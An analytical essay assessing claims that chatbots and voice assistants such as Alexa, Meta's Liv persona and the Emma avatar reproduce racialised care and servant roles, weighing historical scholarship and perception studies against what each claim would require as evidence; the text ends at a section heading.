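# Chatbots and racialised care roles: the criticism, the evidence and the limits of the fixes

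## What does it mean to say that a chatbot reproduces a racialised care role?

People turn to chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language by text or voice, for facts, but also for comfort after a death or advice about a sick child. Critics, many of them scholars of race, gender and technology, argue that these programs repeat old patterns of who serves and cares for whom. These patterns are racialised care roles, meaning caring or serving positions that a society has tied to a particular race, and often to a gender. The best-known example is the Black nursemaid in a white American household. The claim that a chatbot reproduces such a role can mean several things, and the evidence for them varies widely.

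Care work is paid or unpaid work that looks after people's bodies, feelings or households. UN DESA's *International Day of Care and Support*, a page from the United Nations' social affairs department, divides it into direct care, such as feeding a baby or nursing an ill partner, and indirect care, such as cooking and cleaning. The ILO, the UN's labour agency, acknowledged in a June 2024 resolution that care work has no internationally agreed statistical definition. A chatbot can do only the talking part of care, so it can reassure the ill partner but can't change the sheets. Talking and physical work have often been given to different women.

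Racialisation is the process by which a person, job or thing comes to be treated as belonging to a race. The *American Girl's Book* of 1831 included instructions for making a family of white dolls, to which "a black one may then be added as a servant", according to the New-York Historical Society's *Deconstructing Dinah*. Only the doll's colour made it a servant. Laws can have a similar effect. The sociologist Christine Bose points to Taiwan's 1992 Employment Service Law, under which only migrants from five Asian countries could take unskilled jobs such as caregiver or domestic worker, so that nationality came to imply a level of skill.

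Whiteness is a default when people treat white speech, looks and manners as neutral and notice only departures from them as racial. For example, a caller might remark that one receptionist "sounds Black" but never think to remark that another sounds white. In *From Servitude to Service Work*, the sociologist Evelyn Nakano Glenn (1992) found the same habit in feminist theory. Writers who described housework simply as women's lot had treated middle-class white women's lives as the generic female experience and other women's lives as a variant.

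### How care work came to divide by race

In the United States the division followed local hierarchies. Irish and German immigrants made up most of the servants in the Northeast until the First World War. In the South, over the same years, 90 per cent of Black women who worked outside farming were domestics. Glenn calculates from the 1930 census that 48.4 per cent of Black women working outside agriculture were servants or laundresses, as were 39.1 per cent of Mexican American women. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, in *Spiritual and Menial Housework* (1997), gives a higher figure for that year, 63 per cent of Black women earning wages. The two are hard to reconcile, because leaving out farm workers should raise Glenn's figure. Glenn's is probably more reliable, because it comes from the census tables, while Roberts took hers from an earlier law article.

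Both need and public officials pushed women into these jobs. For thirty years from the 1880s, El Paso's segregated schools prepared Mexican children for manual and domestic work. During the Depression, a relief official in San Antonio told Lula Gordon, a Black mother of three, to clean and cook in a private home for five dollars a week or lose all support. Employers believed that Black and Mexican women could not govern their own lives and that hiring them was therefore a kindness. They also believed that Asian servants were quiet by nature. Gender mattered less in some places. Most servants in California until 1880, and in Hawaii as late as 1920, were men, first Chinese and later Japanese.

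After the Second World War much of this labour moved out of the home and into hospitals, nursing homes, restaurants and cleaning firms. Glenn argues that the racial division moved with it. Employers preferred white women for jobs that involved contact with the public and gave the back-room work to women of colour. In 1980 white people were 76.7 per cent of the American population and 86.7 per cent of registered nurses. Black people were 11.7 per cent of the population and 27 per cent of nurse's aides, the lowest nursing grade.

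Women and people of colour still do a disproportionate share of direct care work in the United States. Generations' *As a Matter of Facts*, drawing on PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), counts nearly 5.4 million personal care aides, home health aides and nursing assistants, of whom 85 per cent are women and 64 per cent are people of colour. KFF's *Who Are Direct Care Workers* finds the same skew in 2024 census survey data, with a much narrower count of 2.3 million workers.

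European empires ran their households on comparable lines. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection of historical studies, Haskins and Sen describe race as a primary category of colonial capitalism and control of the home as central to managing it. The British replaced bondage with written contracts that kept much of the old coercion. Forms of address reinforced differences in rank. Anne Elwood, a colonel's wife in India in the 1820s, noted that head servants were always called "Boy", a usage that *Creating the Houseboy* follows across the colonies. But Haskins and Sen also warn that colonial states contradicted themselves on domestic service, and that historians know very little about it in South and Southeast Asia. A critic who calls a chatbot's care "colonial" is therefore not comparing it with a single, well-documented system.

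### Spiritual and menial housework

Glenn's figures show who did which jobs. Roberts asked why some housework earned respect and some did not. Roberts calls housework spiritual when people think it is essential to the moral upbringing of children and the proper running of a home, and menial when they think it is strenuous, unpleasant and requires little moral or intellectual skill. Privileged white women got the credit for the spiritual work, while minority, immigrant and working-class women did the menial work.

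The task itself does not determine which label it gets. Breastfeeding now looks like the closest bond between a mother and a child. Yet when an enslaved woman nursed her mistress's baby, white households treated it as a chore, and the mistress kept the honour of being the child's mother. Roberts finds the same logic in modern child care, where a nanny may spend the whole day with a child and the parents still regard the mother's hour at bedtime as the time that matters. Similarly, the nurse's aides Glenn writes about comforted frightened patients and listened to old people's memories, but their job descriptions classed this work as unskilled.

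Critics can therefore object to both a white-sounding assistant and a Black-faced one without contradicting themselves. Both objections are to the ranking of carers, which changing the assistant's face does not alter. An assistant that gives calm advice in a white-sounding voice draws on the credit white women received for spiritual work and hides the women who did the rest of the care work. An assistant with a Black face that is cheerful and available at any hour recalls a woman whose devotion earned her no standing.

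However, if a white persona and a Black persona both confirm the charge, it is not obvious what design would count against it. A persona is the name, voice, face, manner and backstory given to an assistant. Critics can answer only by naming the features they object to, such as servility or the absence of any visible worker, and accepting that a persona without those features would pass. "Menial" was also the employers' word for the work. Domestic workers often saw it differently. One of them, Pearl Runner, spoke with pride of having put all her children through high school by doing it.

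### The mammy figure and the white saviour story

The mammy figure is the American stereotype of a Black woman happily devoted to the white family she serves. Defenders of slavery used her as proof that enslaved women were content. The historian Catherine Clinton, quoted in the Jim Crow Museum's *The Mammy Caricature*, found only a handful of women in comparable positions in planters' records from the fifty years after the American Revolution. Advertisers later made the figure famous. The owners of Aunt Jemima pancake mix hired Nancy Green, who was born enslaved in Kentucky, to cook at the 1893 Chicago world's fair and tell stories of a happy Old South. They gave the product a name, a face, a way of talking and a past, much as designers do for chatbots today.

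The mammy had counterparts abroad in the Indian ayah, who looked after British children, and the Indonesian baboe, who looked after Dutch ones. *Mammies, Ayahs, Baboes* (Chakraborty, 2018) compares more than a hundred early twentieth-century postcards of the three figures. Ayahs and baboes earned wages while the original mammies were enslaved, but the postcards showed all of them as sexless and wholly attached to the white child. Because Chakraborty gathered the cards from sales and auctions, they show that the image crossed empires but not how common it was.

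In a white saviour story, white people rescue people of colour, who appear mainly as people in need of help. The writer Teju Cole gave criticism of such stories its best-known name, the "White Savior Industrial Complex", in tweets about *Kony 2012*, an American charity's campaign video. Opinio Juris' *Should We Resist the “White Savior Industrial Complex”?* (2012) quotes Cole's complaint that Africa serves as "a backdrop for white fantasies of conquest and heroism". Nieman Reports' *Teju Cole on What Needs to Change to Better Cover Stories* summarises his practical point that aid groups often do harm because they bring their own agenda and do not ask local people what they want.

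The mammy looks after white people and the white saviour looks after others, but in both stories the white people's wishes are the ones that matter. Both stories can describe the same household, as with Glenn's employers, who lived off their servants' work and saw themselves as the benefactors.

### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A chatbot has no race and no memory of plantations or the rest of this history. If it repeats any of these roles, the pattern must have entered during its development.

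A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. That text includes novels, job advertisements, film plots and forum arguments, and the model learns which words tend to go with which people. Developers then adjust the model using examples of good answers or people's ratings of its attempts. Much of the patient, obliging tone that users recognise comes from this stage. Next, the company offering the product writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, for instance that it is a warm and experienced nurse. Finally, somebody picks a name for the chatbot, and perhaps a voice and a face.

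*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the early stages of building a model tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. These stages include collecting text, filtering it for quality, preparing templates for tuning and gathering people's preferences. The skew can arise without anyone intending it. People choose a chatbot's name and face and can change them quickly, but an association learned from billions of sentences is much harder to find and remove.

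### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Critics tend to run together four claims about such a product.

The claim can mean that the assistant itself resembles a racialised carer or servant in how it is presented. Thao Phan, for example, reads Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as a white version of the ideal servant, and critics have described Emma, the US immigration service's avatar, as a stereotyped Latina helper. Close reading of voices, pictures and advertisements can show a resemblance, but not whether users notice it. To find that out, researchers have to ask people what race they hear or see, ideally without prompting them. To establish that a resemblance was intended, they would need the company's own records.

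A claim about casting concerns which roles a chatbot gives to other people in its answers, such as who is the nurse, the cleaner or the rescuer when a user asks for a story. A few examples prove little, because the same request can produce a different story each time. Researchers need to count the roles across many outputs and compare the results with a benchmark, but the choice of benchmark is disputed. If a chatbot made 64 per cent of its care aides people of colour, it would match the share among care aides in the American workforce, but a critic could still say that it was reproducing the racialised role.

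Another question is whether the chatbot gives all users equally good care. Researchers usually check this with a counterfactual test, which sends a system two inputs that differ only in one cue, such as a name or a dialect, and compares the answers. These tests isolate the cue well, but they use invented users, and a difference in wording does not show a difference in anyone's health. Records of what happened to real users would be stronger evidence.

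The last claim is that a caring chatbot hides the labour of people such as those who rate its answers. Researchers can't test this claim with transcripts of conversations; they need contracts, pay records and interviews with workers.

One of these claims can be true of a chatbot when another is not. Critics of presentation have very little to object to in a chatbot with no name, voice or face, but it may still give worse advice to someone who writes in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

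AI fairness researchers have names for two of the harms involved. Claims about presentation and casting concern representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed. Unequal care for users would be a quality-of-service harm, which *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), following Shelby and colleagues, defines as occurring "when algorithmic systems disproportionately fail for certain groups of people". Hidden labour fits neither category well, because the chatbot neither portrays nor serves the workers affected.

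*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's idea of "controlling images", stereotypes that serve to justify oppression, to explain why portrayal can be more harmful than it looks. The mammy stereotype, which was used to defend slavery, is a fair example. Still, a count of stereotyped stories measures only a system's behaviour, and showing the effect of those stories takes separate evidence. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates what a system does, such as producing a stereotype, from what then happens in the world.

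Reducing offensive portrayals can also worsen the service some groups receive. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of the safety training in Meta's Llama 2 model, found that surface-level measures against such portrayals made the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differ across demographic groups. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank's chatbot that refuses to deal with a customer because his name is Mohammed.

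## Are voice assistants and chatbots modelled on white women in service?

Critics have made the claim about presentation most fully for Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo loudspeaker. Amazon launched the Echo in November 2014 as a black cylinder with always-on microphones, and within about three years was selling it in thirty-four countries. In 2019 Alexa had 60 per cent of the American market for voice-controlled speakers and Google Home had 24 per cent, according to Kennedy and Strengers in *Voice assistants*. Because the cylinder has no face, any race or social rank that people find in Alexa has to come from its voice, its manner and the way Amazon and its customers talk about it.

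### Phan's argument

Phan (2019), in *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness*, argues that the domestic servant is a better model for Alexa than the housewife, the model used by most critics who wrote about Alexa and gender. The owner gives an order, the device carries it out, and the owner owes it nothing in return. Phan sees this as an idealised version of the relationship between master and servant in American homes of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

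Many real servants were Black, Mexican, Asian or recent immigrants, whereas Alexa sounds like an educated white woman who is a native English speaker. Phan objects that this gives the household a servant's obedience without any reminder of who used to do such work, or on what terms. In Phan's words, the white voice "decontextualizes and depoliticizes the historic reality of domestic service".

Phan also argues that picturing Alexa as a servant misrepresents who has power over whom. Someone who gives orders to a servant feels in charge, but Amazon kept recordings of what people said to the Echo unless they deleted them by hand, so the company learned much more about the household than the household learned about the company. In Phan's view, this mistaken picture makes it harder to object to surveillance or to notice the labour behind the device.

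Phan's material consists of Amazon's commercials, customer reviews and reviews by technology commentators. The commercials suit her purpose well because they show how the company wanted people to see the product. Customer reviews are weaker evidence. Reviewers are not a representative sample of owners, and quotations can show that some customers talk about Alexa as a servant but not how many do. Race is even harder to find in the reviews. If a reviewer doesn't mention that Alexa sounds white, the reason could be that they treat whiteness as a default, which would fit Phan's reading, but it could equally be that they hear no race in the voice at all.

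Phan offers a plausible interpretation of what the presentation leaves out. None of this material could show that the white voice hides history from users, because that is a claim about how the voice affects them. To test it, a researcher would have to give people assistants that differ only in voice and later ask them about domestic workers, or about what Amazon does with its recordings.

### A voice without an accent

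Phan hears Alexa as white partly because it sounds native and educated, but plenty of Black and Asian Americans sound that way too. The communication scholar Taylor Moran tries to explain why such a voice counts as white. The National Communication Association's *Alexa and the White Femininity of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises Moran's argument that American speech classes, particularly in the 1930s, held up the "nonaccented" masculine voice as the ideal, and that listeners still connect white voices with authority and intelligence. Listeners may also think women's voices weak. Alexa's voice avoids seeming weak by being neither whiny nor cute, so it sounds both authoritative and servile. Moran thinks this mixture makes the device less threatening and helps people accept a microphone in the kitchen.

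Moran's main example is a Super Bowl commercial in which Alexa falls ill and celebrities stand in. The chef Gordon Ramsay berates a home cook who wanted a recipe. The Australian actress Rebel Wilson, asked to help a party host set the mood, talks from a bubble bath about being dirty and sweaty in the bush. The rapper Cardi B doesn't know how far away Mars is and wonders why anyone would go, since there is no oxygen. The actor Anthony Hopkins also fails. In Moran's reading, each failure defines Alexa's voice by contrast. Moran sees Ramsay and Hopkins as too aggressive, Wilson as too brash and too sexual, and Cardi B's New York accent and ignorance as repeating a stereotype of Black women as unintelligent.

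One commercial is weak evidence about an industry, and this one does not isolate race. Three of the four celebrities who fail are white, and all four fail for the same comic reason: they keep behaving like themselves. Only the contrast with Cardi B bears directly on race, and she also differs from Alexa in accent, temper, knowledge and fame.

The digital-literature scholar Mark Marino argues that a chatbot's dialect gives it a race even if it only writes and has no accent. His example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist. Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI*, quote Marino's description of ELIZA's language as "standard white middle-class English, without a specific identifying cultural inflection". In Marino's view, ELIZA is white because its dialect is unmarked. Dihal told the University of Cambridge much the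 same about the assistants in today's phones.

It is hard to see what evidence would count against Marino's claim, because on his account a chatbot has a race whether it writes in African American English or in no marked dialect. ELIZA is also an awkward example. It made many of its replies by rearranging the user's own words, so somebody who wrote to it in a marked dialect would have got part of that dialect back. Marino's claim describes what readers assume better than it describes the program, so it depends on evidence from readers.

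Some designers have knowingly chosen a white voice. Cave and Dihal repeat two stories from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In one, a Black computer scientist gave his app a white voice so as not to "create friction". In the other, an employee working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English for Siri, Apple's assistant, asked his boss about African American English, and the boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market". The second story is about whose speech Siri could understand, not how it spoke. Both are anecdotes, but they show that people in the industry have thought about race and voice in commercial terms.

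A later case comes closer to evidence of what a company intended. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of the voices of its chatbot ChatGPT, after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like hers. In the film *Her*, Johansson had voiced Samantha, an assistant the hero falls in love with. She said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier asked her to voice the system because people would find her comforting. OpenAI said that a different actress had recorded Sky. If Johansson's account is right, the company wanted a particular white woman's voice because people would find it comforting. But Samantha is the hero's lover, a role quite different from a maid's.

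### Deference under abuse

Servants also had to put up with rudeness. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, called its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, after the answer Siri once gave to a user who called it a bitch. The report drew on a 2017 test by a reporter for the news site Quartz, in which Alexa responded to the same insult by thanking the user for the feedback. UNESCO complained that companies had given assistants the voices of young women and written them flirtatious or apologetic replies to remarks that a human employee could report as harassment.

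The communication scholar Heather Suzanne Woods had interpreted Siri similarly. In an exchange described by the National Communication Association, Siri acknowledges an inappropriate comment, defuses the situation and returns to the task, much as Woods thinks women in patriarchal societies have had to do. Woods also argues that this caring manner makes surveillance less frightening, a point similar to Phan's about power.

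The replies are stronger evidence than the commercials, because anyone with a phone could repeat the test and someone at the company had to write or approve each answer. But they are evidence about gender, not race. The tester did not vary the race of the voice or ask listeners what race they heard, and UNESCO's argument concerns women and girls in general. A white maid, a Black maid and a wife might all have had to tolerate the same insult, so the replies don't show which of them the assistants resemble.

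### Wife, servant or secretary

Kennedy and Strengers take the position that Phan rejects. They use the term "smart wife" for AI, connected devices and robots that carry out domestic responsibilities that traditionally fell to wives. Moran's position is between theirs and Phan's, tying Alexa to homemaking and caretaking but also stressing that it is white and servile. *Alexa, Tell Me about Your Mother* (Lingel and Crawford, 2020) instead connects assistants with the history of the secretary. Golden Owens, in a post for the blog Sounding Out!, focuses on Black women. By the 1920s they made up what Owens calls a "permanent pool of servants" across the United States, and early American media overwhelmingly portrayed servants as Black mammies. In Owens's account, virtual assistants now do much of the work that Black workers did.

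Phan's comparison of Alexa to a servant seems more convincing than the comparison to a wife. Alexa keeps shopping lists, sets reminders and turns on lights, which a wife, a housekeeper or a secretary might have done, but its standing in the household is closer to a servant's. A wife has some claim on the household's money and some say in its decisions, at least in principle, while an employer can simply dismiss a servant. People buy Alexa, summon it by its first name and can unplug it. Siri also fit a servant better than a wife when it launched in Britain in 2011, because Apple gave it a male voice there, which made its polite answers and fetching resemble a butler's.

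Whether Alexa is modelled on a housewife or a servant matters because each model implies a different wrong. If Alexa is a housewife, the wrong is done to women in general, and a male or neutral voice might do much to correct it. Glenn's complaint about older feminist writing then applies, because the critic has again treated the white middle-class woman's position as every woman's. If Alexa is a servant, changing the voice's gender leaves the servitude in place, and the critic also has to explain why the servant's voice is white.

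Phan's claim about concealment is much weaker for Alexa's clerical work, such as reading out the day's appointments, than for its housework. Glenn found that employers favoured white women for public-facing jobs, so a well-spoken white secretary who keeps the diary and takes messages would be historically accurate and would conceal nobody.

### Why people imagine AI as white

Alexa's voice fits a wider pattern. Cave and Dihal collected examples from humanoid robots, assistants, stock pictures and films, and concluded that the English-speaking West portrays intelligent machines overwhelmingly as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. Their best evidence comes from film, where white actors played or voiced the Terminator, RoboCop, HAL 9000 in *2001* and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*. The only Hispanic robot they could name was Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, and a white actor voices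 him.

Their picture searches are weaker evidence. In April 2020 they searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" through an anonymous browser. Some of the top results were abstract brains and circuits, and they based their racial reading on two pictures of human hands and two of white robots. Adding "robot" to the search produced more white figures. Quillette's *the white of the ai* (2021) mocked the paper for calling AI White because pictures of it contain a lot of white. That criticism is fair for the plastic robots, since manufacturers also make fridges and earphones white, but it does not apply to the casting of films or to talking dolls with blond hair and blue eyes.

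Cave and Dihal consider three explanations. The simplest is that white designers make white machines without noticing, because they see whiteness as the default. Cave and Dihal think this explanation is incomplete, since white writers and film-makers readily gave other races to aliens. Ming the Merciless, the tyrant in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype, and critics saw Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* as a West Indian caricature. If the same culture gives its aliens other races but makes its robots white, something about robots must explain the difference.

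Their next explanation is that people expect AI to be intelligent, do professional work and hold power, and that white Western culture has long credited white people with all three. Storytellers therefore imagine AI as white. This would explain why the rebels in *Blade Runner* are white even though their uprising is modelled on slave revolts, since a white audience could believe in them as rivals.

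The remaining explanation is that AI promises a life of ease, which wealthier households have so far depended heavily on working-class women of colour to provide. A white machine would let these households keep that ease without the women. Cave and Dihal cite the media scholar Jennifer Rhee, who found that advertisements for household robots "reserve the luxury of liberation from domestic labor for white women" while leaving out the women of colour who do that labour. Phan's argument is nearly the same, but Phan stresses the forgetting of past servants, while Cave and Dihal stress a wish to be rid of present ones.

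Power and service are hard to reconcile as explanations for why machines are imagined as white. If people imagine machines as white because they think of them as superior, a white voice should suit a doctor or a conqueror and sound odd coming from a kitchen gadget. If people want white machines so as to avoid servants of colour, whiteness goes with a low rank. *Race and AI the Diversity Dilemma* (2021), a follow-up by the same pair, argues that white humans and white-seeming machines get a broad range of roles, while people of colour get a narrow range of stereotyped ones. That would allow both the Terminator and Alexa to be white. It also means that nobody can infer a machine's role from its whiteness, so the case that Alexa is a servant has to rest on the commands people give it and on its commercials.

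Cave and Dihal call their methods qualitative and say that all three explanations need further investigation. They also rely mainly on pictures and films, which are much better evidence of what producers have shown the public than of what people hear when a voice assistant speaks.

### The voices on offer

Phan, Moran and UNESCO wrote about assistants whose default voice in the United States was female. By 2026 a female default was no longer the general rule. Since 2021, Apple has had American users choose a Siri voice during set-up. In several languages, Google Assistant gave new users one of two voices at random and labelled the voices by colour. Amazon added a masculine voice for Alexa in 2021 but kept the original feminine one as the default. In 2024, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's menu to nine voices, with names such as Juniper, Cove and Maple and no stated gender or race.

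The voice menus weaken the charge that companies impose a white woman on everybody, but they don't show that the voices sound racially varied. Listeners may still hear a race in a voice named after a tree or a colour, and many owners never change the default. The companies' own descriptions are therefore a poor guide, and asking the public gives better evidence.

### Do people perceive assistants as white?

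Older experiments mostly used robots with visible skin, which chatbots don't have. In one that Cave and Dihal report, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of white and Black people. Across the experiments, between 53 and 70 per cent of participants gave the robot the race that its colour suggested, and 7 to 20 per cent answered that race did not apply.

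Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026), in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, studied technologies without a face, voice or name. Their article in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* reports five main studies, whose plans they all filed in advance (preregistered), and eight supplementary ones. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*. In the opening study, 459 American adults, in equal numbers White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, saw six technologies, including chatbots, robots, self-driving cars and AI in general. For each one, they chose the racial group they associated with it from a list. On average they chose White for 72 per cent of the technologies. The researchers compared this with a benchmark of 50 per cent, which is demanding because the list had six categories.

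Because a list of races encourages people to pick one, the researchers asked another 465 adults the same question with an empty text box. These participants gave a race to 75 per cent of the technologies, and 71 per cent of those answers were White. That means roughly 53 per cent of all answers were White, about 22 per cent named another group and 25 per cent named no race. White was still easily the most common answer, but its share was well below 72 per cent. The pattern held regardless of the participant's race. In a supplementary study with a "no race" button, people who chose a race were still more likely to choose White.

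Even the text box came with a question about race, though, so participants who had never thought about a chatbot's race had to do so then. "Associated with" is also a loose phrase. A participant might write "White" while picturing the people who build computers, without thinking of the computer itself as white. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that people reason from who programs AI, who uses it and whose knowledge goes into it. They also suggest that whiteness is an unstated default in the West and that stereotypes link it with intelligence and expertise. Both ideas resemble explanations that Cave and Dihal had reached by studying films and pictures. Nothing in the experiments corresponds to the idea of a white utopia without servants of colour.

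Dolan reports that participants in Japan and India also tended to associate faceless AI with whiteness. White people are a small minority in both countries, so participants were not simply taking their own group as the norm. They may have been thinking of American technology companies or of the prestige that whiteness can carry abroad, but the association alone does not show which.

The researchers linked the association with whiteness to greater trust in AI's recommendations. They also found that people gave a system less intellectually demanding work when its description said that it had learned from Black and Latino adults' data than when an identical system had learned from data from white adults or people of no stated race. Concern about using data from only part of the population would not explain this difference, because data from white adults is also partial. People treated white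 data much as they treated data with no race attached, as one would expect if whiteness is a default. The division of work also recalls Roberts's distinction between spiritual and menial housework, although the experiment ranked work by intellectual demand and did not concern care.

By contrast, the University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions* describes an experiment in which people rated Black bots as more competent than white or Asian ones. The researcher Nicole Davis attributes this to how unusual Black bots are. Robotics researchers still disagree about whether people perceive robots as having a race, according to Scientific American.

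### The untested half of the claim

None of these experiments tested whether an assistant that seems white also seems like a servant. The results of Gamez-Djokic and Waytz fit the white expert better than the white maid, since people trusted the AI they associated with whiteness, as an employer might trust a consultant, and did not give the harder work to the system linked to Black and Latino data. Phan's reading requires people both to hear a white woman and to treat her as a servant. In the questions about the six technologies, participants gave a race but not a gender, so an answer of "White" could mean a white man.

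Research on gender, in turn, leaves out race. *AI Agents Successfully Recreate the Gender Pay Gap* (Dellinger, 2026) reports a University of Limerick study in which 189 knowledge workers did tasks alongside AI assistants in a virtual reality office, then decided what to pay them. The assistants worked identically, but participants paid a male figure called Johan about 10 per cent more on average than a female one called Johanna. This supports the view that people undervalue help when it seems to come from a woman, but the study did not test race.

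Gamez-Djokic and Waytz have a further project under way. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* lists job displacement, trust, objectivity, fairness and willingness to rely on AI among the project's topics, but not servitude. Researchers could test whether people associate assistants with servitude by asking what an assistant reminds them of before mentioning race or gender. *From tools to thieves* (2025) did something similar for AI in general, collecting the public's metaphors and analysing them for warmth and competence. If people who hear Alexa as a white woman offered "maid" more readily than "secretary" or "expert", that would support Phan's argument with evidence from users as well as from advertisements.

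## What happens when an assistant is given a Black or brown identity?

Giving an assistant a Black or brown identity does not necessarily satisfy critics who object to white ones. Meta released a chatbot with such an identity, Liv, and the start-up Nuance Labs released two video avatars, Emma and Nora. Critics described Liv and Emma as digital blackface, their term for the use of Black faces, voices or speech online by people or companies that are not Black. The name comes from the make-up white performers once wore to play comic Black characters on stage.

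### Liv

*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of companion chatbots, reports that Meta introduced AI-run profiles on Facebook and Instagram in September 2023. One of them was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Liv's Instagram profile said it was an AI managed by Meta. But its generated pictures, such as one of a young girl in a ballet costume, imitated a real mother's account, according to EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'*. The profiles drew wide attention only after a Meta executive, Connor Hayes, described a future in which AI users would have bios and profile pictures. GZERO Media reports that people then began complaining about the existing ones.

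On 3 January 2025 Karen Attiah, a columnist at The Washington Post, questioned Liv and published the exchange. When she asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv named Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and praised its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Althouse (2025) reproduces the passage in *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me*. When Attiah asked who had made it, Liv listed ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, and called the absence of Black creators a "pretty glaring omission given my identity", according to Fortune (2025). Common Dreams' *'Genuinely Weird' and 'WTF'* reports another answer, in which Liv suggested that its makers had treated white as the default identity.

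Liv's account of its makers is very weak evidence about Meta. Liv had no access to a staff list unless somebody had put one in its instructions. A Black persona is likely to apologise for the lack of Black creators when a sceptical journalist asks it about diversity, whoever built it. Attiah seems to have seen the problem, since she called the exchange "odd and X-File-y and dystopian" in an NPR interview that WUSF (2025) carried.

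Liv's answer about heritage is better evidence, because the objection is to the answer itself and not to anything it reported. But Attiah had asked about heritage, so holidays and food were an obvious reply. The food alone doesn't make the answer a caricature either. Aisha, a chatbot from the Black-led group Onyx Impact, suggested jerk chicken when the group's chief executive asked about dinner in a demonstration covered by The Washington Informer. The invented family is harder to defend, because a woman who praises her mother's cooking is remembering something, and Liv had no mother. Meta had given a program the authority of a Black woman's experience when no Black woman had had that experience.

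Other users made the charge more bluntly. One called the profile "digital Blackface on steroids", according to Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts, Including A “Black Queer Momma”*. The Advocate quotes another who asked why Meta allowed AI to appropriate identities when people could not.

Meta deleted the profiles within days but did not concede the point about race. In a statement that the cartoonist Taylor (2026) quotes in *Off Script*, Meta blamed a bug that stopped people from blocking the accounts. The deletion therefore shows that the profiles had become an embarrassment, but not that Meta agreed with the critics.

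Liv fits a racialised care role only loosely. It was presented as a mother and offered users friendship, but its imaginary children were its own, whereas the mammy figure devotes herself to a white family. The case supports a complaint about impersonation much better than one about servitude.

### Emma and Nora

Seattle-based Nuance Labs released Emma on 9 November 2026. On a video call, Emma looks and sounds like an expressive young Black American woman and reacts while the user is still talking. Nuance Labs explains in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) that an actress supplied the face and voice and helped the company record how she listens, reacts and speaks. The company wanted one person's mannerisms because averaging many faces mutes expressions, and training a system to match labels such as "joy" makes them cartoonish. It also wrote a personality for Emma, which is meant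 to be quick-witted, disagree with people and admit that it is an AI.

The actress is Courtney Goffney, a 29-year-old Californian. A week after Emma, the company released Nora, based on the Indian American actress Brinda Dixit. Frances-White (2026) reports in *A tech lab has put its latest AI service avatar online* that the company intends Emma for work such as customer service, coaching, sales and education. She also cites a BBC News report that Emma had 70 million views on social media in a week, mostly of people mocking its malfunctions. IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (2026) describes a video in which someone asks Emma to say the letter A a hundred times and it produces garbled noises that resemble screaming and laughing.

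Frances-White objects that prestigious roles go to white actors and avatars while service jobs go to avatars of women of colour. White actors played 76.9 per cent of the leads in Hollywood films in 2025, and the first AI "actress", Tilly Norwood, is white with an upper-class British accent. But when Nuance Labs made avatars for service industries, it chose a Black woman and an Asian woman.

The question is fair, but two avatars from one company can't show a pattern in the industry, and film stars are an odd benchmark for customer-service agents. A count of the faces of all the avatars that companies sell for service work would be better evidence. The history is also an imperfect match, because Emma and Nora would do the public-facing work that the employers Glenn describes preferred to give to white women. If Nuance Labs had cast two white women, it would have been open to Phan's criticism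 of Alexa.

The charge of digital blackface depends more on who made the choice. A week after the launch, *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reported a backlash against an avatar that copied a Black woman's image, expressions and mannerisms. Frances-White relates that the magazine Ebony found apparently no Black women on the company's team. In *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, the blogger Jalloh (2026) accepts that Goffney agreed to the use of her likeness and was paid for it, but asks who was in the room when the company decided that the product's listening face should be a Black woman's. Nuance Labs has not answered, and Jalloh argues that people treat silence as an answer because outsiders cannot inspect a company's hiring.

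### The mocking videos

Frances-White also worries that videos humiliating a Black-looking avatar will make some viewers more likely to dehumanise Black women. When she put this to Emma on a video call, it agreed and called the cruelty "a rehearsal". That agreement is weak evidence, because she had just told Emma her own view. But when she claimed that half of all interactions between people and bots are abusive, Emma asked where the number came from and what counted as abuse. The company's attempt to make it less agreeable therefore seems to have had some effect.

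The view count doesn't show how many viewers enjoyed the humiliation of a Black woman. Some may have liked seeing an expensive gadget break, and the trick with the letter A has no obvious connection with race. To separate these motives, researchers could give people a Black-faced and a white-faced avatar with identical faults, compare the abuse, and then check whether the people who had abused the Black one treated Black women any differently. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to fear that the mockery affects how people treat real women, but there is little evidence that it does.

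### What Goffney's consent settles

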